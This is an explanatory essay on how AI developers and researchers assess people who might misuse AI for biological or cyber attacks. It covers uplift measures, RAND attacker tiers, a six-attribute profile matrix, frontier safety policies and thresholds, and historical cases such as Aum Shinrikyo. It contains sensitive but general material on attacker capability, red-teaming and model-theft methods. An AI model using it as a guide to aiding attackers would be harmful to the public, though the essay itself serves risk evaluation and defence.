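# Assessing the capabilities of people who might misuse AI

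## Why the attacker's own ability matters to AI risk

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or developing a biological weapon. The amount of harm depends on the system and on the user's knowledge, time, money, access to equipment and collaborators. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers therefore try to assess the people who might misuse a model as well as the model itself. Most of the evidence comes from biology and cybersecurity.

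The same AI model can add different amounts of risk depending on who uses it, so a test of the model alone would not reveal how much risk it adds for a given user. For example, a beginner who has never worked in a laboratory and a trained biologist with her own bench might both ask a model for help with the same difficult project. The beginner gets a plan, along with explanations of many things the biologist learned years ago, but then has to carry out the plan with untrained hands. The biologist already knows most of what the model tells her but can act at once on the one suggestion that is new to her. To illustrate with invented figures, the model might raise the beginner's chance of finishing from 1% to 11% and the biologist's from 20% to 40%.

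### The basic terms

A threat actor, or attacker, is a person or group that might attempt misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the attacker's intention to distinguish misuse from a mistake, in which a system causes harm that nobody asked for. Actor capability is what a threat actor can accomplish, given skill, knowledge, money, time, equipment and organisation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. This definition covers both people and machines. Because capability depends on conditions, a chemist who loses access to a laboratory loses much of her capability even though she keeps all of her training.

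Uplift is the change in what a person can accomplish when given AI, compared with the same person or similar people without it. Measuring it requires an unaided baseline, which is how often people of a given type succeed without AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the comparison group keep its search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools, since otherwise the measured uplift would include help that a web search would have given.

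Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could do with existing tools, including existing models. It is similar to uplift, but the two can differ. A new model might help a beginner far more than a search engine would and still add little marginal risk, if an equally helpful model is already free to download.

The last term is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or from colleagues and that is hard to write down. It accounts for much of the difference between the beginner and the biologist. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study with people who had no laboratory experience, separates uplift in knowledge from uplift in what people achieve at the bench, because there is a large gap between describing a design and executing it, especially for people without expertise. AI has begun to narrow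 part of that gap. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, which usually requires knowledge gained through practice. However, good troubleshooting answers on paper don't show that a beginner could turn them into working results.

### Effective capability

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the dependence on the user into a schematic relation. Their subject is civilisational catastrophe, and misuse is one of several pathways they examine. In words, the relation is:

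effective capability = *f* (the user's unaided capability, the AI's capability, external access)

External access covers whatever else the assisted user can draw on, such as tools, information or equipment. The relation is uncalibrated, with no units or measured values, so nobody can use it to calculate how dangerous a given person with a given model would be. Sienicki and Sienicki also allow for cases in which AI gives the user no advantage. How much it helps varies with what the user already knows, what they are trying to do, how often the model is right and which uses its developer blocks. An unreliable model could well hurt a beginner's performance more than it helps, since beginners are the least able to spot a wrong answer.

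The relation does not specify the shape of *f*, which determines who gains most. Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale of skill, the beginner is at 1, the biologist at 8 and the model at 7. If the model substitutes for the user wherever it is better, effective capability is the larger of the two numbers, so the beginner rises to 7 and the biologist stays at 8. If the model instead multiplies the user's skill by, say, 1.5, the beginner rises only to 1.5 and the biologist reaches 12. Real tasks probably mix both patterns, with the model replacing book knowledge and multiplying practical skill. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly enable novices.

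How much the attacker's own ability matters may also differ by field. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes humans as the source of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk but marks the source of cyber risk as variable, because an attack carried out entirely on computers could in theory run without human involvement. The more of the work a model can do by itself, the less the user's skill should matter. The user's manual work, equipment and materials will matter for longer in attacks that require laboratory work.

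### Percentage points and ratios

Researchers report uplift as a percentage-point difference or as a ratio, and the two measures can rank the same users in opposite order. The biologist's rise from 20% to 40% is larger in percentage points (20, compared with 10 for the beginner's rise from 1% to 11%), but the beginner's rise is much larger as a ratio (elevenfold, compared with twofold).

Vaccaro and colleagues favour measuring uplift as a ratio, *U*, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. A *U* of 1 means no effect, and a *U* of 5 means a fivefold improvement. Because a ratio has no units, they can compare studies that measure accuracy with studies that measure speed. But if nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and *U* becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite *U* as a warning that the model has made something newly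 possible for that user, which they say deserves the closest scrutiny. That is a reasonable use of the ratio, but an infinite *U* doesn't show how much the model helped. A group that goes from no successes to one in a hundred gets the same score as a group that goes from none to ninety in a hundred.

The choice also affects what researchers look for. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing a sample large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example *U* ≥ 5. A study using that threshold would be designed to detect the beginner's elevenfold gain but not the biologist's doubling, even though the doubling adds twice as many successes per attempt.

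An estimate of total risk needs the increase in percentage points, because that converts into a number of successful attacks. If 1,000 beginners and ten biologists all made one attempt, the model would raise the expected successes from 10 to 110 among the beginners and from 2 to 4 among the biologists. If only 20 beginners tried, the model would add two successes among them, the same as among the biologists. A ratio can be used for this calculation only if the baseline is also known. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models several kinds of cyberattack and expresses the effect of AI as a ratio to baseline risk. With the AI available at the time, the largest relative increase in risk was for phishing by the lowest tier of attacker, while expected risk fell for espionage by the top tier and for one kind of ransomware attack by a middle tier. These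 results rest on estimates, and the ratios alone do not show whether phishing, after its increase, accounts for more damage than espionage.

### Capability and intent

The chance that a person causes harm is the chance that they try multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they try. If either is close to zero, the person poses little threat. Many professional virologists have skills that would worry a biosecurity official, but almost all of them spend their careers fighting disease. Likewise, a malicious person who cannot carry out an attack is, for the most part, not a threat.

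Societies try to limit both people's capability to cause harm and their intent to do so. Shah and colleagues observe that institutions prevent deliberate harm partly by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, and partly by making it undesirable, as when the prospect of prison deters people. AI most directly affects capability. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, the user supplies the harmful objective and the model changes what the user can accomplish, so a system can follow its instructions perfectly and still increase the danger. Greater capability can also increase intent. Shah and colleagues point out that AI might help attackers evade detection, which would weaken the deterrent, and that greater destructive potential could itself make attacks more attractive.

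Researchers can measure capability by setting volunteers a task and counting how many finish it, but no comparable experiment measures how many people would attempt mass murder. Most studies therefore measure capability and leave intent to other evidence. Their results apply to people who are already trying, so reading them as the probability of an attack overstates the risk, perhaps by a very large factor. Safeguards can also be divided into those that address capability and those that address intent. Chin lists know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who its users are, among the measures against intentional harm. Such a check might establish that someone is a qualified biologist at a real institution, which is evidence both that their purpose is legitimate and that they would know how to use what the model provides.

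### A population, a stand-in or an individual

"Assessing attackers" can refer to three different objects, and evidence about one of them does not carry over automatically to another.

One thing to assess is how many people in the world, as a count or a share, could carry out a given attack with AI and without it. Shah and colleagues are referring to this when they warn that AI could greatly expand the pool of individuals able to cause severe harm. Even a small uplift per person can matter if it makes many more people able to carry out the attack.

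Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they recruit volunteers, called a proxy population, and measure how well they do on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. This produces a success rate under stated conditions, which is valuable because it comes from observation. But researchers cannot tell from an 11% success rate how many people outside the study resemble the volunteers, or whether a determined attacker would do better than someone taking part for a fee.

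The remaining object of assessment is the individual user, and the question is whether that person should have access to a particular capability today. Shah and colleagues propose restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users, which requires a decision about each applicant. Averages help little with these decisions, because a provider may know that beginners gain more than specialists from a model without knowing which of the two an applicant is. A wrong decision may deny a particular person a research tool or give them a dangerous one.

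### Where attackers enter risk management

Developers make assumptions about attackers well before anyone runs a test. In threat modelling, a practice Shah and colleagues adopt from cybersecurity, analysts work out how harm could happen, including who might attack, why, and how the model could help them. The results inform capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. One threshold that Shah and colleagues discuss is whether a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon in a way that meaningfully increases their ability to cause severe harm. Shah and colleagues call such thresholds fairly abstract and say that "meaningfully" needs a number, but it is just as important to define "amateur".

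*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) draws three requirements for uplift studies from developers' safety frameworks. The users must be non-experts. The assistance must enable them to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. The model must give expert-level instruction, with an uplift that is statistically significant and large enough to matter. A study that meets all three can still miss the case of the biologist, because the first requirement excludes her from the sample.

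Even a fully automated test rests on assumptions about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of scoring a model by whether it solves a task at least once in five attempts or at least once in a hundred. The appropriate number of attempts depends on whether the attacker has the time and money to keep trying. Zhang argues that evaluators should write down such assumptions before testing, since results are otherwise hard to interpret or compare.

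Explicit references to assessing people are rarer, and one of them is ambiguous. Chin sorts catastrophic risks by source and lists three measures for risks from AI systems and one for risks from humans, "capability evaluations". The only explanation of that entry is a citation to an article on the ethics of AI value chains. It could mean evaluating what people can do, or evaluating models to find out what they would enable people to do. Chin uses the same phrase for models elsewhere, citing work on model evaluation. The analysis of CBRN risk also favours the second reading. Chin classes that risk as human in origin, but names the model's capabilities as the hazard and describes the human only as a malicious actor. The entry is therefore weak evidence that assessing attackers is an established measure in its own right.

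The stronger argument for assessing potential attackers is that tests of the model alone leave out the user. Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, typically ends once the output appears. It does not show whether anyone could use that output, or whether they could have managed without it. The researchers propose comparing three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. If people with the AI do no better than the AI alone, they may simply be passing on its output, and their skill matters little. If they do better, they are contributing something themselves, and the next step is to find out which users can do so.

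Tests of the model come first because they are quick and repeatable. If a model fails tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, Shah and colleagues treat this as evidence that it lacks the capability to cause severe harm, in which case heightened safeguards are unnecessary. They see trials with people as most useful when other tests leave it unclear how much a model would help different attackers. Such trials can take months, and a newer model may be released before the results are. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose fitting a regression that predicts *U* from a model's benchmark scores, and saving new trials for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a preset limit. But the regression would reflect the people in the original trials, so one fitted to data from beginners offers no sound basis for predicting how much the same model would help a biologist.

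## How attackers are described and graded

To judge whether a result for beginners also applies to someone else, an evaluator needs a description of both. A threat actor profile is a written description of an attacker's skill, money, time and other resources. Evaluators use these profiles to design tests and interpret the results. The best-known schemes for grading attackers come from cybersecurity. AI developers have borrowed some vocabulary from these schemes, but they usually describe attackers much more briefly, sometimes in a single phrase.

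### Grading skill alone

Companies and governments share records of cyberattacks in a standard format called Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), published by the non-profit standards body OASIS. In a record, an analyst can grade an attacker's sophistication at one of seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator or strategic. *Threat Actor Sophistication*, the part of the standard that covers this grade, defines "none" as a complete novice and "strategic" as someone who can influence supply chains to plant weaknesses in products. In Zhang's summary, attackers at the bottom run tools they don't understand, those further up set up their own workflows, and those near the top discover unknown weaknesses.

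The grade covers only skill. STIX has a separate entry for resources, because an attacker may be brilliant with almost no money, or unskilled with the means of an organised crime ring.

The STIX levels came out of committee discussion. A draft on an OASIS mailing list in August 2016 had at least nine levels, and one of its drafters was still asking what one of its technical terms meant. The draft ranked a "specialist" above an "architect", although the two differ more in job than in skill. The published standard records jobs, such as malware author, separately from the levels. Zhang regards the levels mainly as labels for sharing intelligence and considers them poorly suited to deciding how strong the attacker in a test should be.

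### RAND's single scale

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, took the opposite approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Their subject is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need in order to run the model. They merged funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access into one scale of operational capacity (OC) with five tiers. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuses the same definitions:

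| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal equipment |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
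| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state support |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

Each tier includes the capacities of all the tiers below it. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so the tier numbers rank attackers without measuring how far apart they are.

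RAND then asked experts how feasible each of 38 methods of attack would be for each tier, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. OC3 contains both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. An employee has far less money and expertise than ten professionals but already has access to sensitive material. RAND puts them together because defending against either takes a similar investment. That makes sense for a company buying defences, but it's much less helpful for someone testing a model, because an insider and a syndicate would want quite different help from it.

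The later RAND report applies the tiers to the theft of unpublished research know-how. Its experts judged several methods feasible even at OC1, including using exposed login details and exploiting badly configured systems, because these rely mainly on the defender's mistakes. Where defences are that weak, an attacker's tier is a poor predictor of whether the attack will work.

### Zhang's six attributes

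A single scale doesn't easily fit a rich amateur or a penniless expert. For such cases, RAND advises choosing the closest tier and adjusting. Zhang instead grades six attributes separately and defines a profile as one tier from each, or a range of tiers where the evaluator is unsure. Five attributes have five tiers and one has four, which allows 12,500 profiles.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | What the tiers rest on |
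|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Prompts existing tools; runs own model; builds systems around models; alters weights; extends what is possible | STIX levels, checked against AI courses |
| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed; aware; educated; skilled; authoritative | Theories of skill acquisition and tacit knowledge |
| Organisational capacity | 1–4 people; 4–12; 12–30; 30–100; 100 or more | Studies of lone attackers, and a typology of terrorist groups applied to 254 cases |
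| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; own purpose-built facilities; large-scale facilities | A cybersecurity model that separates owned from borrowed infrastructure |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; to $50,000; to $1 million; to $10 million; above | Costs of past attacks, checked against current prices |
| Time horizon | Under a day; to a week; to a month; to six months; longer | Terrorists' planning times and hackers' time inside networks |

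Some of these attributes are closely related. Infrastructure is what the attacker already controls, while financial capacity is what the attacker could buy. Domain knowledge means knowledge of a field such as biology or hacking, excluding anything AI could supply.

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. The lower financial tiers draw on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Data on expensive operations are so sparse that Zhang calls the top tier a preliminary attempt. The time tiers draw partly on preparation times in American terrorism cases, though only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable dates. They also use data on how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone detected them, a median of fourteen days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation and treats both as rough proxies.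 A terrorist's preparation and a hacker's intrusion may therefore fall in the same time tier even though they aren't really comparable.

The matrix is most persuasive when Zhang uses it to plan a test. Zhang compares a lone extremist with a criminal group of five. The extremist has graduate training in microbiology, a shared university laboratory, several months and very little money. The group has moderate funds and better AI skills, but little knowledge of its targets and only about a week. Zhang recommends different tests for the two, although a quick assessment might rate both "moderately capable". The test for the extremist should use trained scientists and planning tasks, since a model would add little to what such a person knows. The test for the group should run over several linked sessions and check whether the model supplies the knowledge its members lack.

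Zhang also cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when the tester pays for more tokens (the units of text a model processes). A test run on a small budget can therefore understate what a wealthy attacker could do with the same model.

### Attackers in developers' safety policies

Zhang also surveyed the twelve developers that had published a frontier safety policy by 21 April 2026. These policies set out how a developer will test for severe risks and respond to them. Zhang copied every description of an attacker that each policy gave for CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations.

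Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either field, and xAI offered at most the word "terrorists". Anthropic described attackers who might seek biological or chemical weapons but none for cyber. The remaining seven (Amazon, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had entries in both fields, though some contained very little about the attacker. G42 specified an "individual with only introductory biology experience" for biology, but only "a determined actor" and a list of techniques for cyber. Meta's cyber entry mentioned teams of human experts only as a comparison for the model's work.

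Google DeepMind's entry was the only one to refer to RAND's tiers. The company reasoned that the people likely to gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal a model. This is a good use of a profile because it separates the skill needed to steal a model from the skill needed to misuse one.

The policies also attach different labels to similar people. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would include someone with a bachelor's degree in biology. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. Microsoft gives "STEM education" as its example of a medium-skilled actor. So after testing the same group of graduates, OpenAI could report that a model helps novices, while Microsoft could report that it helps medium-skilled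 actors.

Several of the companies say they want realistic tests. OpenAI, for instance, aims to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test is realistic until the developer has said which attacker it should resemble. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, disclose the least about this. DeepSeek and MiniMax, among others, have published little or nothing about the attackers they have in mind, even though a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public.

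Some of the wording in the survey was already old by April 2026. Magic's policy dates from July 2024 and OpenAI's from April 2025.

### Two descriptions in the matrix

Magic, which develops AI for programming, has one of the fullest descriptions in the survey. Its policy considers whether a talented attacker at the level of a computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon's description for CBRN weapons is "a non-subject matter expert" and nothing more. In Zhang's matrix the two come out as follows:

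| Attribute | Magic's attacker | Amazon's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Blank | Blank |
| Prior domain knowledge | Tier 2 or 3, by inference | Tiers 1 to 3, by inference |
| Organisational capacity | Tier 1, if "actor" means one person | Blank |
| Operational infrastructure | Blank | Blank |
| Financial capacity | Tier 3 or 4 | Blank |
| Time horizon | Tier 4 | Blank |
| Matching profiles, out of 12,500 | 80 | 7,500 |

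Magic states only the time and the money outright. The $1 million is hard to grade because it falls exactly on the boundary between two tiers and covers only computing power, so the attacker's other funds are unknown. A computer science student probably knows something about security, but we can only guess how much. Such a student could probably also run a model at home, though Magic doesn't say so. The missing information about infrastructure matters more, because a student who already has administrator privileges at an electricity company is far more dangerous than one who starts from outside, and both fit the description.

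Amazon's phrase specifies one attribute, and only partly, since it's debatable whether someone with "some specific expertise" (tier 3) counts as a non-expert. Many of the 7,500 profiles are absurd, but very different tests would still satisfy the phrase. Amazon could give non-expert volunteers an afternoon and a search engine, or give a funded team of non-experts a laboratory for a year. If the model made no difference in the first test and a large difference in the second, the phrase would give no basis for deciding which result counts.

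### Thresholds that depend on the attacker

The choice of attacker matters most when a developer has tied it to a capability threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical background. Its higher one, CB-2, concerned "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" in the version of the policy that Zhang surveyed. The thresholds also differ by weapon, since CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 covers novel ones. An expert-backed team that wants help with a known weapon therefore fits neither description exactly.

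By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had reworded CB-2 so that a model crosses the threshold if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms and policies, recorded the change in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to the policy.

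The change looks like more than a clarification. The older wording focused on how much a team gains from the model, while the newer wording focuses on whether the model can do the work of a person the team lacks. A model could greatly speed up a team with its own specialists without being able to replace any of them.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. These statements are consistent under the newer wording but would have been harder to reconcile under the older one, although Anthropic did not specify in its summary whether the uplift applies to novel weapons or only to known ones.

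Anthropic graded later models similarly. In July it put Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. On 1 September it gave Mythos 5.1 the same grade, "with some uncertainty", and explained that rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of that model, treats it as reaching CB-1. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

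Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

The threshold for people with little training has so far had the most practical effect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. It is harder to judge how much a model helps expert attackers, partly because the result depends heavily on who does the testing. MCNAIR independently assessed the decision on Mythos 5.1 and found that it rested mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. In that testing, the models failed to provide good strategic judgement,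 expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Zhang notes that such exercises are sensitive to the particular people involved and the resources they get. A different group of experts might have got more or less out of the same model.

### The case for a shared scheme

Zhang wants every developer to fill in all six attributes in its safety policy and to explain, for each new model, how the tests reflected them. Outside auditors could check whether the tests matched the attributes, and a public registry could record each profile before the results were known. Zhang's main argument is that this would make companies' results comparable. If one company measures marginal risk for undergraduates and another for professionals, each is, in Zhang's phrase, "measuring a delta against a different zero", and nobody can tell from the results which model adds more risk.

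Zhang cites a precedent from finance, a 2022 study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon of six agencies that rate companies on environmental and social conduct. The agencies' ratings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence arose because the agencies assessed different attributes. The researchers had to build a common classification before they could compare the ratings.

One objection to a shared vocabulary is that developers face different threats. A company that sells a programming assistant has little reason to model the same attackers as one whose model excels at biology. Zhang replies that developers can share a vocabulary without agreeing about which attackers matter, and that sharing one makes their disagreement visible. This answers the objection, but results from companies that test against different profiles still couldn't be compared. Readers would, however, know why.

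False precision is a more serious worry. Zhang says the tiers within each attribute do not overlap, yet a cell of four people fits two organisational tiers and a budget of $1 million fits two financial ones. Zhang's own examples show how hard it is to grade consistently. Zhang describes the criminal group as having "intermediate technical fluency" with AI but codes it as tier 3 ("advanced") instead of tier 2 ("intermediate"). The group also rents its infrastructure, but its code is for attackers who own and control theirs. If the scheme's designer assigns codes that don't match the descriptions, other users probably will too.

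The matrix is also untested. It comes from a master's capstone project, and Zhang assessed its quality against a published list of thirteen criteria without outside raters. Zhang reports no trial in which several people graded the same attacker, and no evidence that filling in a profile first makes an evaluation more accurate.

These weaknesses mostly affect the tiers. The list of attributes is useful even without tiers, because it exposes gaps like those in Amazon's description and takes a developer perhaps a page to fill in. Developers could use plain quantities, such as one person, three months and $1 million of computing power. Anyone could convert those figures into tiers later, but couldn't recover them from the tiers alone. Auditing and a registry organised by tier would need better evidence that different people assign the same grades. Several evaluators could test this with little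 effort by independently grading the attackers in the twelve policies and comparing their answers.

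## What past attackers could and could not do

Researchers can check written profiles against real attackers by comparing what those attackers had with what they achieved. Few terrorists have tried to use biological weapons, and most of those who tried failed. Researchers have learned most from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with far greater resources than the "novices" and "non-experts" in developers' policies.

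### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the group's weapons programmes with the help of senior members, some of whom were on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making.

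Lack of money was not the constraint. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The cult also had trained people. The head of its biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine, then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a physician. But the cult chose weapons that depended on bacteria, and its virologist lacked practical experience with them. In Zhang's matrix, Aum would be in the top tier for money and time. Its domain knowledge is harder to grade, because its lead biologist was highly educated but inexperienced at this task.

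The biological programme took shape after Aum's humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered his followers to acquire botulinum toxin. They made large amounts of liquid, but it had no effect on test mice. They still released it at several sites, and nobody fell ill. That autumn police arrested three leaders over a land purchase. The cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid.

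Aum started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. It obtained only a vaccine strain and began mass production without evidence that the material was dangerous. The releases in 1993 harmed no one, and members who accidentally inhaled the material reported no ill effects. A further attempt with botulinum toxin also failed.

Aum pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones and eventually switched to the chemical ones. The chemist who led the chemical work had a master's degree in organic chemistry, according to Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*. The cult killed people with sarin, a nerve agent, more than once. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation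 to Terrorists*.

Bleek thinks the biological programme most likely failed because Aum never had a dangerous organism. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared police could trace a purchase, and this limited what it could get. Two members said they knew the anthrax strain was harmless and planned to modify it, which Bleek thinks they almost certainly could not have done. He calls the failure overdetermined because, even with a better organism, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members and spread it effectively.

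Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, emphasised practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said at the launch of the study's first edition, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a properly trained person could make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

Poor management also played a part. Asahara directed the work on whims, and the cult had a short attention span and largely ignored technical difficulties. Members also researched earthquake machines and mirrors several miles wide that would float in space. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

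These explanations matter for AI because a model could help with some of the problems but not others. A good human or AI adviser could have told Aum that its material was harmless. But the cult's tests on mice had already shown this in 1990, and its members went ahead anyway.

### Attacks that needed less skill

The Rajneeshees, a religious group with a commune in rural Oregon, achieved more with biology than Aum did because they attempted something much easier. In 1984 they wanted to make local people too ill to vote in an election, so they contaminated restaurant food with a common cause of food poisoning. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. Carus (1998, revised until 2001) surveyed the twentieth century in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* and found no other terrorist attack with a biological agent that verifiably made anyone ill.

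Some groups needed almost no skill. Dark Harvest, a British protest group, acquired anthrax by collecting contaminated soil, apparently from an island where the military had tested a weapon during the Second World War. The soil was very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the group only wanted to make a political point. The two founders of R.I.S.E., by contrast, wanted to kill most of the human race. Carus concludes that people with such ambitions lacked the capability to carry them out.

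We therefore can't infer much about a group's skill from its success unless we also know how difficult its plan was. The Rajneeshees were able to cause food poisoning, but their attack is not evidence that they could have produced a weapon like the one Aum wanted.

### What the counts measure

Righetti uses two collections of past cases in a model of the risk from lone attackers. One is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, which the START consortium at the University of Maryland maintains. According to Tin and colleagues, an event qualifies if it is deliberate, involves actual, planned or threatened violence, and is the work of people acting independently of a state. The database excludes purely criminal cases but includes plots that never became attacks.

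The 263 cases that Righetti describes as successful attempts to obtain a weapon, out of 581 attempts in the database, are almost certainly attacks and attempted attacks. Binder (2025), documenting the database in *Foundational Datasets*, reports very similar totals of 593 events between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. One of his tables also has a column headed "success", which gives the number of attacks divided by the number of events.

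| Cases | Total | Counted as successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CBRN events, as Righetti quotes them | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| All CBRN events, in Binder | 593 | 284 | 48% |
| Biological events, as Righetti quotes them | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Biological events, in Binder | About 132 | 28 | 21% |
| Lone actors, any CBRN weapon, in Righetti | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Lone actors seeking biological agents, in Righetti | 48 | 10 | 21% |
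| Terrorists in Carus, without threats and hoaxes | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| All confirmed terrorist cases in Carus | 27 | 8 | 30% |

Under the attack definition, a group succeeds if it sprays a harmless liquid but fails if it builds a working weapon and is then arrested. Cults have a 61% success rate in Binder's table, even though the best known of them harmed nobody with its biological weapons. The 10 in 48 figure for lone actors is therefore better read as the share who got as far as trying an attack.

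Carus instead counts the groups that acquired a biological agent. He examined 54 alleged terrorist cases and could substantiate 27. In 8 of these the group acquired an agent, in 6 it only showed interest, and the other 13 were threats or hoaxes. Righetti's figure of 8 in 14 leaves out the threats and hoaxes. This is reasonable for measuring success among people who were really trying, though Carus warns that he could not always tell how serious a group's interest was.

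Acquiring an agent is also a weak measure of competence. Carus's eight successes include Dark Harvest, which acquired contaminated soil, and apparently Aum, although he found no evidence that the cult produced any pathogen or toxin.

Both groups are also small. If they were random samples, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 34% around the 21% for the 48 lone actors, and from about 33% to 79% for Carus's fourteen cases. The real uncertainty is greater because neither group is a random sample.

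The difference between chemical and biological events is clearer in the number of deaths. Tin and colleagues found 965 deaths in chemical events between 1990 and 2020, or 2.22 per event, and 19 in biological events, or 0.15 per event. These averages include plots that never became attacks. Binder counts fewer deaths overall, 546 up to 2024, because he includes only those that the weapons' CBRN effects are known to have caused.

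Binder concludes that attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skill, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and confined to criminals with inside access. A companion database covers 541 individuals, including criminals. It records the education of only 148 of them, of whom 54 had some postgraduate study and 51 some undergraduate study. These figures may overstate how well educated the group was, because journalists may be more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than the lack of one. Twelve individuals acting alone each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

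### The dispute over tacit knowledge

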